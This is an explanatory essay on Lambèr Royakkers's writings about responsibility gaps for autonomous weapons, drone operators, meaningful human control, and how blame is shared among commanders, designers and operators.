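# Lambèr Royakkers on autonomous weapons, responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

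## Who is Royakkers, and what is the responsibility gap he writes about?

Lambèr Royakkers is a Dutch ethicist of technology and professor of the ethics of the digital society at Eindhoven University of Technology. Since 2010 he has written, mostly with co-authors, about who is responsible when a military robot kills wrongly. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrong and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. A soldier who shoots prisoners can be blamed and perhaps put on trial. But if a machine picks the target, its programmer may say she could not foresee the decision, its commander may say he did not make it, and putting the machine on trial makes no sense. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps occur and whether they are a reason to ban autonomous weapons. Royakkers thinks commanders and developers can usually be held responsible for what these weapons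 do, but he has also publicly called for a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

### Career and writings

Royakkers studied technical mathematics, philosophy and social sciences at Eindhoven University of Technology, and law at Tilburg University. He earned his doctorate at Tilburg with a dissertation on deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In September 2007 he became associate professor of military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy in Breda. His Eindhoven profile page gives two end dates for that post, 2012 in the biography and April 2014 in the list of positions. It also lists an affiliation with the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, which studies the social consequences of new technology. His two regular co-authors on military robots are Rinie van Est, a physicist and political scientist from the Rathenau Instituut, and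 Peter Olsthoorn, a military ethicist from the Defence Academy.

His main texts on the subject are these:

- *The cubicle warrior* (2010), by Royakkers and van Est: an article on operators who control armed robots from a distant computer screen.
- *Overal robots* (2012), by Royakkers, Daemen and van Est: a Dutch book on robots in the home, care, traffic, policing and war.
- *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility* (2014), by Royakkers and Olsthoorn: an article on commanders, designers and operators, which leaves out robots that learn.
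- *Just Ordinary Robots* (2015), by Royakkers and van Est: a book that ranges from drones to sex robots, according to the campus news report Cursor's *Robotisation should not lead to dehumanization*.
- *Lethal Military Robots* (2018), by Royakkers and Olsthoorn: a book chapter that revises the 2014 article and adds learning robots.

### Two conditions of responsibility

Royakkers and van Est take their account of what responsibility requires from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if he controls his behaviour and its consequences. Royakkers and van Est take this to mean that he must decide voluntarily and knowingly.

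The control condition excuses people who did not act freely, for instance because someone coerced them. The knowledge condition excuses people who did not know the relevant facts, but only if their ignorance was reasonable. An officer who never asks how a new weapon distinguishes soldiers from farmers is therefore not excused by his ignorance. In 2018, Royakkers and Olsthoorn keep both conditions and count organisations as well as people as responsible agents. They mention further requirements, such as a causal link between the behaviour and the harm, but set them aside.

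### How learning machines open a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), whose paper *The responsibility gap* cites the same page of Fischer and Ravizza. Matthias and later writers therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility, and much less about what those conditions are.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer hands over control of a device by explaining in the manual what it will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the device behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Some accidents fit neither case. A technician on Earth may lose a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to reach it. Society blames nobody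 for such a loss and bears the cost collectively.

Machines that learn while in use disrupt this division, because their rules for acting change after they leave the factory. Suppose the Mars vehicle stores images of the terrain and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to steer. It then drives into a hole, though the operator never commanded it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route based on what it had learned on Mars.

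Matthias argues that better engineering will not remove the problem. A programmer can inspect and correct a conventional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, which Matthias thought nobody could interpret directly. A system that learns by trial and error in its working environment also has to make errors to improve. Control passes step by step from the designer to the machine and its surroundings, until no person has enough control over some of the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

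Matthias thought that society could no longer do without such machines and would have to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws. In a footnote about lifts that learn traffic patterns, he conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning of the dangers. A person can thus lack control over a particular act of a machine and still be responsible for putting it into use. The later argument that commanders and designers are responsible for autonomous weapons relies heavily on that distinction.

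### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against a class of weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There is no malfunction and no targeting error. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument has three steps:

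1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths that occur in it, and for civilian deaths in particular.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, neither the programmer, nor the commander, nor the machine can justly bear that responsibility.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the rules of conduct in war, *jus in bello*, would lose their force. The principle of discrimination, which requires combatants to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets, has to bind somebody, and prosecutors need a person to charge. He accepts that nobody is to blame for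 some accidents. A weapon fails his test only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties.

The second step rules out candidates for responsibility. If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, the risk passes to those who deploy it. More importantly, the more a system learns, the less its makers can predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

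The commander is a harder case, because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, since the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. He argues that the machine itself can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that humans would find morally compelling. He does not believe that machines will ever have this capacity. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little moral understanding to be held responsible for what they do.

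An army could still make it a rule that the officer is responsible for everything the robot does. Sparrow objects that this would be unfair to the officer, though he also thinks that excusing the officer would wrong the people killed. His argument also depends on a strong form of autonomy, in which machines act on something like their own beliefs and values and revise them through experience. A weapon that selects targets within programmed limits may fall well short of that.

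### Moral and legal responsibility

Sparrow means both moral and legal responsibility, and Matthias mostly treats the two together, though one can exist without the other. *Moral responsibility* makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame. *Legal responsibility* is whatever statutes and courts assign, and a law can make a manufacturer pay for damage even when nobody did anything blameworthy.

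Royakkers's papers are about moral responsibility, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn take their conditions for it from Fischer and Ravizza. The papers discuss law as a means of assigning this responsibility, through product liability and through command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for war crimes they ordered or failed to take reasonable measures to prevent. In *Overal robots*, Royakkers and colleagues deny that defective military robots operate in a legal vacuum, because product liability law already covers manufacturers who fail to take reasonable care. They may well be right, but a court's power to order compensation does not show that anyone deserves blame.

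A responsibility gap also differs from a case in which the people responsible are hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter which denies that AI necessarily creates responsibility gaps, illustrates the difference with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each of them was to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Royakkers co-wrote a book about it in 2015. An investigation can make progress on this problem, but in a true gap it would find nobody responsible.

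### Classes of robot and places in the loop

How serious the threat of a gap is depends on the weapon. Royakkers and Olsthoorn distinguish three classes:

- A *semi-autonomous robot* needs a human to act before it selects or attacks a particular target. The Predator and Reaper drones can fly to their objective by themselves, but an operator decides whether to fire.
- An *autonomous robot* selects and attacks targets itself, within limits that its makers programmed in advance. Royakkers and colleagues give the example of robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea that can shoot intruders without human intervention.
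- A *learning robot* is an autonomous robot that can also change its own behaviour through experience after it leaves the factory.

Matthias's argument applies directly only to learning robots, and Royakkers's view of these has changed. In 2012 Royakkers and colleagues wrote that armed learning robots, which they thought were still decades away, would lead to a responsibility gap. By 2018 Royakkers and Olsthoorn held that the commanding officer is normally responsible even when such robots are used, though they admitted that some gaps may remain.

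A second set of terms describes the human's role. A person *in the loop* approves each attack. A person *on the loop* supervises the weapon and can intervene. When humans are *out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the weapon is active. A semi-autonomous robot has a human in the loop by definition, while an autonomous one may operate with or without a supervisor. Royakkers and colleagues saw a trend in military robotics from humans in the loop towards humans out of the loop. They attribute it partly to the growing amount of information from different sources, which machines can combine far faster than people can.

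*Meaningful human control* is the demand that human control over the use of force be real and not merely formal. An operator in the loop may do little more than press a button when a screen prompts him. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers used the phrase in a 2015 open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. But Royakkers and Olsthoorn found that the phrase still lacked a satisfactory definition.

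### Does a gap make a weapon impermissible?

Most replies to Sparrow try to show that the programmer or the commander is responsible after all. Royakkers and van Est also question his first step, that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths. They argue that whether an act is permissible does not normally depend on whether people can hold someone responsible for it afterwards. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) and credit the point to a reviewer of their article. A lawful strike on an ammunition depot does not become wrong if the officer who ordered it dies the next day, and bombing a school is wrong even if someone is certain to be tried for it.

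Royakkers and van Est allow an exception where a clear rule makes accountability a condition. Their example is permission to use a playground as long as the users appoint someone to put everything back in place. Sparrow could answer that the laws of war contain such a rule, and that he is judging a whole type of weapon rather than a single strike. Royakkers and van Est say only that military operations are complex and often lack clear rules. This reply is weak because confusion on the battlefield does not determine what the laws of war require. They call Sparrow's claim "disputable", which is about as much as their argument supports. The 2018 chapter does not return to Scanlon, but it cites the philosopher Vincent Müller for a similar conclusion, that rare killings for which nobody is responsible do not by themselves require a ban.

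If the doubt is sound, a responsibility gap does not by itself make a weapon impermissible. It may still be a serious defect, and Royakkers and van Est give two reasons for caring about it. The first is that many people, especially victims and the public but often soldiers too, find it morally unsatisfactory if civilians die and nobody is responsible. Royakkers and van Est concede that the search for a culprit can be misguided, but think it reasonable where there are civilian casualties. The second is that people want to learn from mistakes, which may not happen if nobody has to answer for them. This reason supports investigation more directly than it supports blame, since investigators can find out what went wrong without declaring anyone guilty.

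Royakkers and van Est then turn from the dispute over Sparrow's premise to the operator. Sparrow had granted that human approval of every decision to use lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but they doubt even that.

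## Does keeping a human in the loop secure responsibility?

Sparrow's concession assumes that whoever approves an attack is responsible for it. Royakkers and van Est argue that this can fail for the cubicle warrior, because the system he works in affects both what he understands and what he controls. Their argument has five steps:

1. Physical distance, and screens that resemble computer games, lead operators to see the enemy as less than human.
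2. Dehumanisation produces moral disengagement. This is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the processes that switch off the guilt which normally restrains people from harming others.
3. A disengaged operator concentrates on hitting the blip on his screen and does not fully grasp what his decision does to people. The knowledge condition therefore fails.
4. As robots take over more of the work, the operator moves from controlling them to monitoring them, and intervenes only when something goes wrong. This weakens his control too.
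5. The person who pressed the button may therefore not be fairly responsible for the deaths.

The fourth step draws on research on *locus of control*, the extent to which people believe outcomes depend on what they do. People who believe they have little control are more likely to go along with harmful decisions.

The article is inconsistent about how strong its conclusion is. It grants that operators are responsible "in general" but denies that anyone can "reasonably" hold them responsible, and much of its argument concerns robots that did not yet exist in 2010. It makes most sense as a claim that the operator's responsibility is already doubtful in some cases and will become more so.

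### Three developments that could make it worse

Royakkers and van Est accept that killing by remote control is stressful. An operator may watch a massacre he cannot stop, or see civilians die from his own missile, and then drive home to dinner with his children. One proposal to reduce this stress is to replace realistic images of the battlefield with abstract ones, which they call "photo shopping the war". This would be technically easy, but it would remove what reminds the operator that his targets are people. In the extreme case, he would think he was playing a game while he killed real people on the other side of the world. Such an operator would clearly fail the knowledge condition, though the article presents this as a horror scenario, not an existing practice.

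Another development is the *moralization of technology*, the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis's term for building moral rules into equipment instead of relying only on people to follow them. The article's example is the *ethical governor*, software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on with US Army funding. It turns the laws of war into formal prohibitions and obligations and suppresses lethal actions that would break them. If the camera images suggested that the people in view were not combatants, the software could advise the operator against firing, and a later version might refuse an order to fire.

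Royakkers and van Est fear that operators would then leave the moral judgement to the machine. They borrow the term *moral buffer* from *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). A moral buffer is something, such as a computer interface, that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. For example, hospital doctors who rely on APACHE, a system that predicts when further treatment would be futile, may come to feel that the computer decided to switch off life support.

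Cummings wrote about decision-support systems in general. Royakkers and van Est extended the argument to ethical governors, which Cummings did not discuss. The argument fits them imperfectly, because a governor that only blocks unlawful shots still leaves the decision to fire with the operator, and a warning that children are present gives him knowledge he might otherwise lack. But he may start to treat the absence of a warning as permission. This is credible because, in an experiment Cummings describes, 39 of 40 subjects followed incorrect automated advice even though other evidence contradicted it and they could have checked.

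The last development is that robots process information faster, which puts operators under more pressure to decide quickly. Royakkers and van Est cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a sign that automated systems can force commanders to decide before they are ready. They expect future operators to receive an overly "clean" picture of the battlefield, in which software has already merged some reports and discarded others. Because operators cannot tell what went into the picture or how reliable it is, they cannot foresee the consequences of their decisions. Royakkers and van Est conclude that these operators do not control their decisions either.

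The Vincennes case supports only part of this. The controllers were on a ship in combat, not in a distant cubicle, and their display was not clean. According to Cummings, investigators blamed an overly complex display, which did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. The controllers had to work this out from successive readings, in their heads or on scratch pads. They believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away.

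The Patriot missile system, which Cummings also discusses, is a better example of time pressure. During the Iraq war it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and often incorrect.

### How good is the evidence?

For dehumanisation, Royakkers and van Est rely on Bandura's theory and on quotations from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), including a young drone pilot's remark that the work is "like a video game". Other studies they cite linked moral disengagement to support for military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia, and the research on locus of control concerned ethical decisions in general. They did not study drone crews themselves. This evidence makes disengagement plausible, but it does not show how common disengagement is among people who kill by remote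 control.

Some of the article's reasoning is doubtful whatever the data show. Locus of control is a belief about oneself, and an operator who feels powerless still has control if he is able to stop an attack. The article infers, with little argument, that operators who feel powerless lack control.

The step from disengagement to missing knowledge has a similar weakness. Bandura's theory explains how ordinary people bring themselves to do terrible things, but explaining an act does not usually excuse it. A guard who has learned to regard his prisoners as subhuman still knows that he is killing them. Royakkers and van Est require more for responsibility: a "vivid awareness" of what is at stake. By that standard, artillery crews who never see the people they kill would hardly ever be responsible for a death. The argument is stronger if the missing knowledge is factual, such as whether the figures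 on the screen are armed.

Moral disengagement is also hard to detect from the outside. Bandura applied his theory to drone warfare in 2017. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, replied that Bandura had assumed that American drone strikes were an illegitimate use of force, whereas crews from other countries operate in recognised armed conflicts under international humanitarian law. Disengagement means suppressing guilt that one would otherwise feel, so an operator who feels no guilt after a lawful strike on a combatant may have had none to suppress.

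### What drone crews wrote in their diaries

More direct evidence comes from Rauch and Ansari's *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*. They obtained private diaries that 43 people who worked in the US Air Force's drone programme had kept for between six months and twelve years. The group included pilots, sensor operators, technicians and support staff, whose colleagues had encouraged them to take part. Rauch and Ansari also interviewed all 43, and one of the researchers visited a drone base several times.

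The diaries contain much more moral feeling than one would expect from the 2010 argument. Crews followed the daily lives of families on their screens. One diarist had watched a family's wedding and, after an American strike, the burial of several of its members. After firing, crews kept watching to see who was dead. Rauch and Ansari call this closeness at a distance *distanciated intimacy*. Many diarists were proud of protecting soldiers on the ground and also felt guilt or horror when a strike killed children. Rauch and Ansari saw nobody deny responsibility to relieve such feelings. Some crew members suffered from sleeplessness, post-traumatic stress or drug abuse, and 14 of the 43 eventually left the organisation.

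These findings weaken the first two steps of the argument. An operator who watches his victims on video for a long time may get closer to them than a bomber pilot does, so physical distance need not lead him to dehumanise them. The findings also weaken the third step's claim that operators do not realise they are killing people.

They do not fully refute these steps. People who keep diaries and agree to share them may be more reflective than their colleagues, and some of what the diarists said looks like disengagement. The largest group, 20 people, coped by falling back on military values. One diarist decided, after months of struggle, that it was not a soldier's job to question authority. This resembles displacement of responsibility, one of Bandura's mechanisms of disengagement. Another crew member spoke of a need to "clean the world".

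The diaries better support the worry about factual knowledge. Crew members complained that they had very little information about why a particular person had become a target. One diarist asked how anyone could know that a man was an insurgent, and that the load under the sheet in his truck was not just part of his harvest. Royakkers and van Est treat awareness of the stakes and knowledge of the facts as one kind of awareness, but this diarist was vividly aware of what was at stake and still could not tell whether the killing was justified.

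### Can a disengaged operator still be negligent?

Operators may be to blame for their own lack of knowledge. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report a reply along these lines by the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who holds that operators who lack moral awareness still have a duty to take adequate steps to find out the morally relevant facts. An operator can be negligent if they fail to take those steps and rely on a technology that puts innocent lives at risk.

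This reply is strong because it uses a standard that Royakkers and his co-authors themselves accept, that ignorance is an excuse only if it is reasonable. A screen that resembles a game does not excuse an operator who could have asked for a second look at a blurred image and did not bother. But the reply works only where the operator could have done something. A Patriot operator with ten seconds and a misleading display had little opportunity to investigate. He might have raised concerns during training, if he understood the system well enough to see its problems. Otherwise the negligence lies with the people who designed the display or put it into service.

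Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention this reply at the end of their discussion of operators but do not answer it. Their conclusion is milder than that of the 2010 article, which said that operators "have lost control over their decisions" and have become marionettes. In the 2018 chapter, operators have only "partly lost control", and the conditions of responsibility "might not always be met". The milder claim is easier to defend, since knowledge and control come in degrees and an operator can deserve only part of the blame.

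However, the chapter keeps the psychological explanation and also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as support. Milgram told his subjects to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was somewhere else. But drone crews see the people they attack, so these results may weaken the argument as much as they support it.

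There is also a practical reason not to excuse operators too readily. Cummings describes a computerised flight simulation experiment in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results performed better overall, and made fewer mistakes from trusting the automation too much, than those who did not. If soldiers react in the same way, telling operators that they will not have to answer for their decisions could lead them to check the machine less carefully.

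### A better interface

Royakkers and van Est want to restore the operator's responsibility by giving him back the awareness and control it requires. They propose interfaces that convey the moral reality of an attack while dampening the strong emotions that can lead to war crimes. The idea comes from Sparrow's later work on the design of unmanned weapons.

They admit that this is a challenge and do not offer a design. The two aims conflict because the images that remind an operator that he is killing people are often the ones that distress him. In the diaries that Rauch and Ansari studied, detailed video produced both moral awareness and suffering. Abstract symbols might reduce the suffering, but the operator may lose the awareness too.

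The conflict is less severe for factual information. A display can show how certain an identification is, or whether an aircraft is climbing, without being more graphic. This would not make an operator feel the weight of a killing, but it would help him judge whether to go ahead. But extra facts take time to read, so they are of little use to an operator who has only a few seconds to decide.

### What this means for meaningful human control

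If the argument is even partly right, requiring a human to approve every attack does not guarantee meaningful human control. The human must also understand the situation well enough to judge it and be able to refuse approval. Royakkers and Olsthoorn add that moralised technology could blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous robots, because the machine may in practice determine the operator's decision. A weapon that formally has a human in the loop can then work much like one without.

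Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also conclude that being in the loop is not enough, and they too start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If children were at the target, for example, it would have to register this and adjust its behaviour accordingly.
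- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A system can perform well in tests and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A weapon that recognised combatants by something that merely happened to appear with them in its training data would be just as unreliable, and an operator who saw only its correct answers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

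The tracing condition allows responsibility to be traced to an earlier time and to other people. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, an operator may be responsible for failing to check a system before relying on it. If he could not have checked it, responsibility may trace back to its designers.

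Royakkers and van Est ask whether the operator himself is responsible, but this account shifts attention away from him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon that meets both conditions can in principle be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves the individual attack. Human approval is then neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for such control. However, they doubted that the robots of 2018 could track the distinctions that the laws of war require, and thought such robots would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

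They also describe how a gap can arise even when many people are involved. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. Commanders may accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No single person then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

The conditions leave much to judgement, such as how reliably a system must respond and whose reasons count. They also do not ensure that a weapon does any good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and is plainly culpable.

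### Approving what an AI proposes

The operator's position matters more now that armed forces use AI to propose targets. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes two American examples. Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses machine learning to identify and track potential targets in drone footage. ATLAS, a system for ground vehicles, aims to let crews find and engage targets three times as fast as they could manually. It presents a list of "objects of interest" from which the human chooses. Schwarz argues that such systems limit the operator's capacity for moral judgement, because the software determines much of what the operator sees and how quickly he must respond. The argument is philosophical and does not rest on measurements of how operators behave.

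*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a civilian experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to select from. The drone crashed in the last situation whatever they did.

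Participants with a single option had the formal power to reject the AI's choice, but they still felt less responsible for the crash than participants with more than one option. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. They rejected the AI's choice in only 22 of about 700 decisions. That choice was correct in every situation but the last, so the low number of rejections does not prove that they had stopped thinking.

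The experiment supports the view that reducing a person's role to approval weakens the sense of control. It also suggests that offering more than two options adds little, because participants with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Designers could abuse this by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly choose, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. However, participants with one option made the most accurate decisions, so an army might restrict its operators' options to improve accuracy and thereby weaken their sense of responsibility.

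These results do not transfer directly to war. The participants were not soldiers, nobody could die, and the AI was far more reliable than a targeting system is likely to be in combat. The experiment also measured whether people felt responsible, but an operator who feels innocent may still be responsible because they were negligent.

Keeping a human in the loop can also put too much blame on the operator. Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which human operators take the blame for failures that were not entirely in their control. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the people behind the automated parts of the system. An approval step can therefore make it easy to find someone to punish without making that person more likely to deserve it.

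## Who is responsible when the weapon selects its own target?

When a weapon selects its own targets, no operator approves the attack, so responsibility has to lie with other people. Royakkers and Olsthoorn look to the officers who send the weapon into battle and the companies that build it. They hold in both their 2014 article and 2018 chapter that the commanding officer is normally responsible.

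### The commander

Even if nobody controls a robot directly, someone has to plan the operation, lay down the rules of engagement, set the robot's parameters and deploy it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn therefore think command responsibility will usually cover armed robots. They quote Armin Krishnan, who wrote in a 2009 book that the manufacturer is at fault if the robot leaves its specified parameters, and the commander if the circumstances make its use illegal.

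The doctrine requires commanders to take reasonable measures against war crimes, so they need to understand what the weapon is likely to do. An officer who knows that a robot mistakes tractors for tanks, and sends it into farmland at harvest time, has no excuse. But under the same standard, officers are not responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee, and a robot that learns may produce many such consequences.

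Royakkers and Olsthoorn address this gap with what Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call "blank check" responsibility. Someone of high rank, such as a general or a president, agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do, knowing that their behaviour is unpredictable. The consent must be informed and free. If someone forces an officer to accept, responsibility arguably passes to the person who forced them. If nobody volunteers, the army should not deploy the weapon.

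Champagne and Tonkens compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers under her do even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. They do not endorse autonomous weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to halt the weapons' development.

With this addition, Royakkers and Olsthoorn consider the commander's case settled. They grant that renouncing some autonomous robots "might be a good idea for many reasons", but think that unclear responsibility "is probably not among them". They add that whether anyone would want the responsibility is a different question.

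### The designer

Commanders are less obviously responsible when a weapon malfunctions. In October 2007 a robotic gun in South Africa fired hundreds of explosive rounds and killed nine soldiers. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think it could be unjust to blame a commander for such a malfunction or a programming error, so they consider whether the people who made the weapon are responsible.

Sparrow argues that designers cannot control a learning machine. Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply, drawing on the political theorist Marcus Schulzke, that a learning robot can develop new solutions, but only within the limits of its initial programming. Designers set those limits and should base them on international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement.

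This works for limits that software can enforce, such as a boundary on a map, but less well for the most important rule, which is to spare civilians. Royakkers and Olsthoorn object to Arkin's plan to program the laws of war into robots because these laws need interpretation and an understanding of complex social situations, which robots lack. If they are right, designers cannot program the rule against attacking civilians as they would a boundary, and a robot can commit a serious wrong while staying within its programmed limits.

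Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour holding designers responsible through legal liability. Governments then do not have to foresee every effect of a new technology. The burden falls on developers, who know the technology best and are best placed to prevent harm, and the threat of having to pay encourages them to be careful.

In Western countries the main condition for liability is negligence, which means that a manufacturer failed to do something that morality or the law required. The standard is *reasonable care*. The law does not spell out what this involves, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn note that designers of military equipment rarely answer for accidents caused by poor design. They want regulation to make the standard concrete:

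- Under the *precautionary principle*, which comes from environmental policy, developers and armed forces would have to assess possible hazards before introducing a robot on a large scale, even if science cannot yet establish how serious the hazards are.
- Rules for risk assessment could follow ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots that lists basic hazards and sets requirements for reducing them.
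- Robots should have an emergency stop in case they malfunction.
- Governments should decide how much error they will tolerate in distinguishing targets and judging proportionality, and license a robot only after thorough testing and inspection. This proposal comes from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller.

The factory standard, ISO 10218, can help with only part of the problem, because an industrial robot is safe if it injures nobody, whereas a weapon is built to injure people. The standard may help engineers stop a gun from swinging round by itself, but it doesn't specify how many civilians a robot may mistake for soldiers. Royakkers and Olsthoorn leave that number to governments. An emergency stop is useless if nobody is watching or the enemy has jammed the signal.

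Royakkers and Olsthoorn admit that trials cannot reproduce the confusion of battle. A robot that learns may also no longer behave as it did when the government licensed it. As a partial remedy, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) mentions preventing the weapon from learning during a mission. Engineers could then test what it had learned before sending it out again, though the army would lose some of the advantage of a machine that adapts.

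### One destroyed lorry, four causes

Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a road, and the weapon destroys a lorry carrying a family. According to Royakkers and Olsthoorn, who is responsible for the deaths depends on what went wrong.

- **Unlawful order.** The commander told the weapon to attack every vehicle on a road that refugees were using. The commander is responsible, and there is no gap.
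- **Faulty sensor.** A heat sensor failed, and the software took the lorry for an armoured vehicle. The manufacturer is responsible if it neglected to test the sensor or to make the weapon hold fire when the sensor failed. If it took every reasonable precaution, nobody was negligent and a gap remains.
- **Disclosed limitation.** The manufacturer had warned that the weapon could not tell lorries from troop carriers at dusk, and the commander sent it out at dusk anyway. Sparrow would hold only the user responsible. Royakkers and Olsthoorn also see a case against the manufacturer, because a weapon with such a defect poses an unacceptable risk and a warning does not make it safe. There is no gap, but the two may dispute their shares.
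- **Unforeseen learning.** After weeks in the field, the weapon had come to treat vehicles that stop near a bridge as ambushes. The lorry had broken down there. The officer who signed the blank check answers for the deaths. If nobody signed, the army should not have deployed the weapon, and whoever did so is responsible for that decision.

The last case depends entirely on the blank check, because without it the family could still have been killed even though everyone involved had acted carefully and lawfully.

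### The gaps that the chapter concedes

Royakkers and Olsthoorn are more cautious in the chapter's conclusion than in its section on commanders. They repeat that the commanding officer is normally responsible, even for learning robots, but say that responsibility gaps "cannot always be avoided". They find these gaps among designers and operators.

Champagne and Tonkens meant the blank check to cover everything the robots do, "normal or abnormal", so an officer who signed it would also accept responsibility for the faulty sensor. Royakkers and Olsthoorn nevertheless think it could be unjust to blame a commander for a malfunction. They do not explain why an officer may escape blame for a fault that nobody could detect, but not for learned behaviour that nobody could foresee. If consent makes it fair to blame the officer, it should do so in both cases.

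They admit that gaps exist but rely on Müller's view that rare gaps do not require a ban. He argues that in civilian life people expect only *due care* from those involved in a risky activity. Regulation should make killings for which nobody is responsible less frequent. This answer to Sparrow differs from the blank check, which was supposed to ensure that somebody is always responsible.

They also draw on Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who study *responsibility practices*, the arrangements by which people settle in advance who answers for what. Noorman and Johnson argue that designers choose how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and that a system is badly designed if it includes a robot for which no human is responsible. On this view, an apparent responsibility gap is often somebody's fault. If an army fields a weapon without deciding who will monitor what it learns,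 the people who approved that arrangement have failed, even if they could not foresee a particular death.

But arrangements of this kind spread responsibility widely, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn recognise that this can create the problem of many hands. A policy brief, *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), describes the many people, decisions and technologies behind a use of force. Each is a point at which an army can apply accountability or fail to. In the case of the lorry, investigators might have to compare the contributions of the engineer who chose the training data, the official who granted the licence and the officer who planned the patrol, and they might find that none of the three did much wrong.

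### Can an officer deserve blame by agreeing to it?

Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow that blaming the officer is not unfair if she has consented to it. They admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, since it blames someone with no causal link to the act beyond the agreement, but they argue that consent removes the arbitrariness.

Consent may well make it fair to punish the officer, but it does not follow that the officer deserves blame. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he defaults, she has to pay, but he is the one who broke the promise to repay it. A father who offers to go to prison for his son's crime does not become guilty of it. Like the loan guarantee, the blank check ensures that someone will bear the consequences.

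This problem is especially serious for Royakkers and Olsthoorn, because they begin from the control and knowledge conditions. Champagne and Tonkens openly drop the requirement of a causal link, so their view is at least consistent. Royakkers and Olsthoorn adopt the blank check without saying that it replaces control with consent. On their own theory, the officer can be blameworthy for signing the check and deploying the weapon, but not for a killing that she neither controlled nor could have foreseen.

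Even with the officer's signature, the victims' relatives also do not get the reasons that Sparrow thought they were owed. She could explain why she deployed the weapon, but she never had a reason for killing this family.

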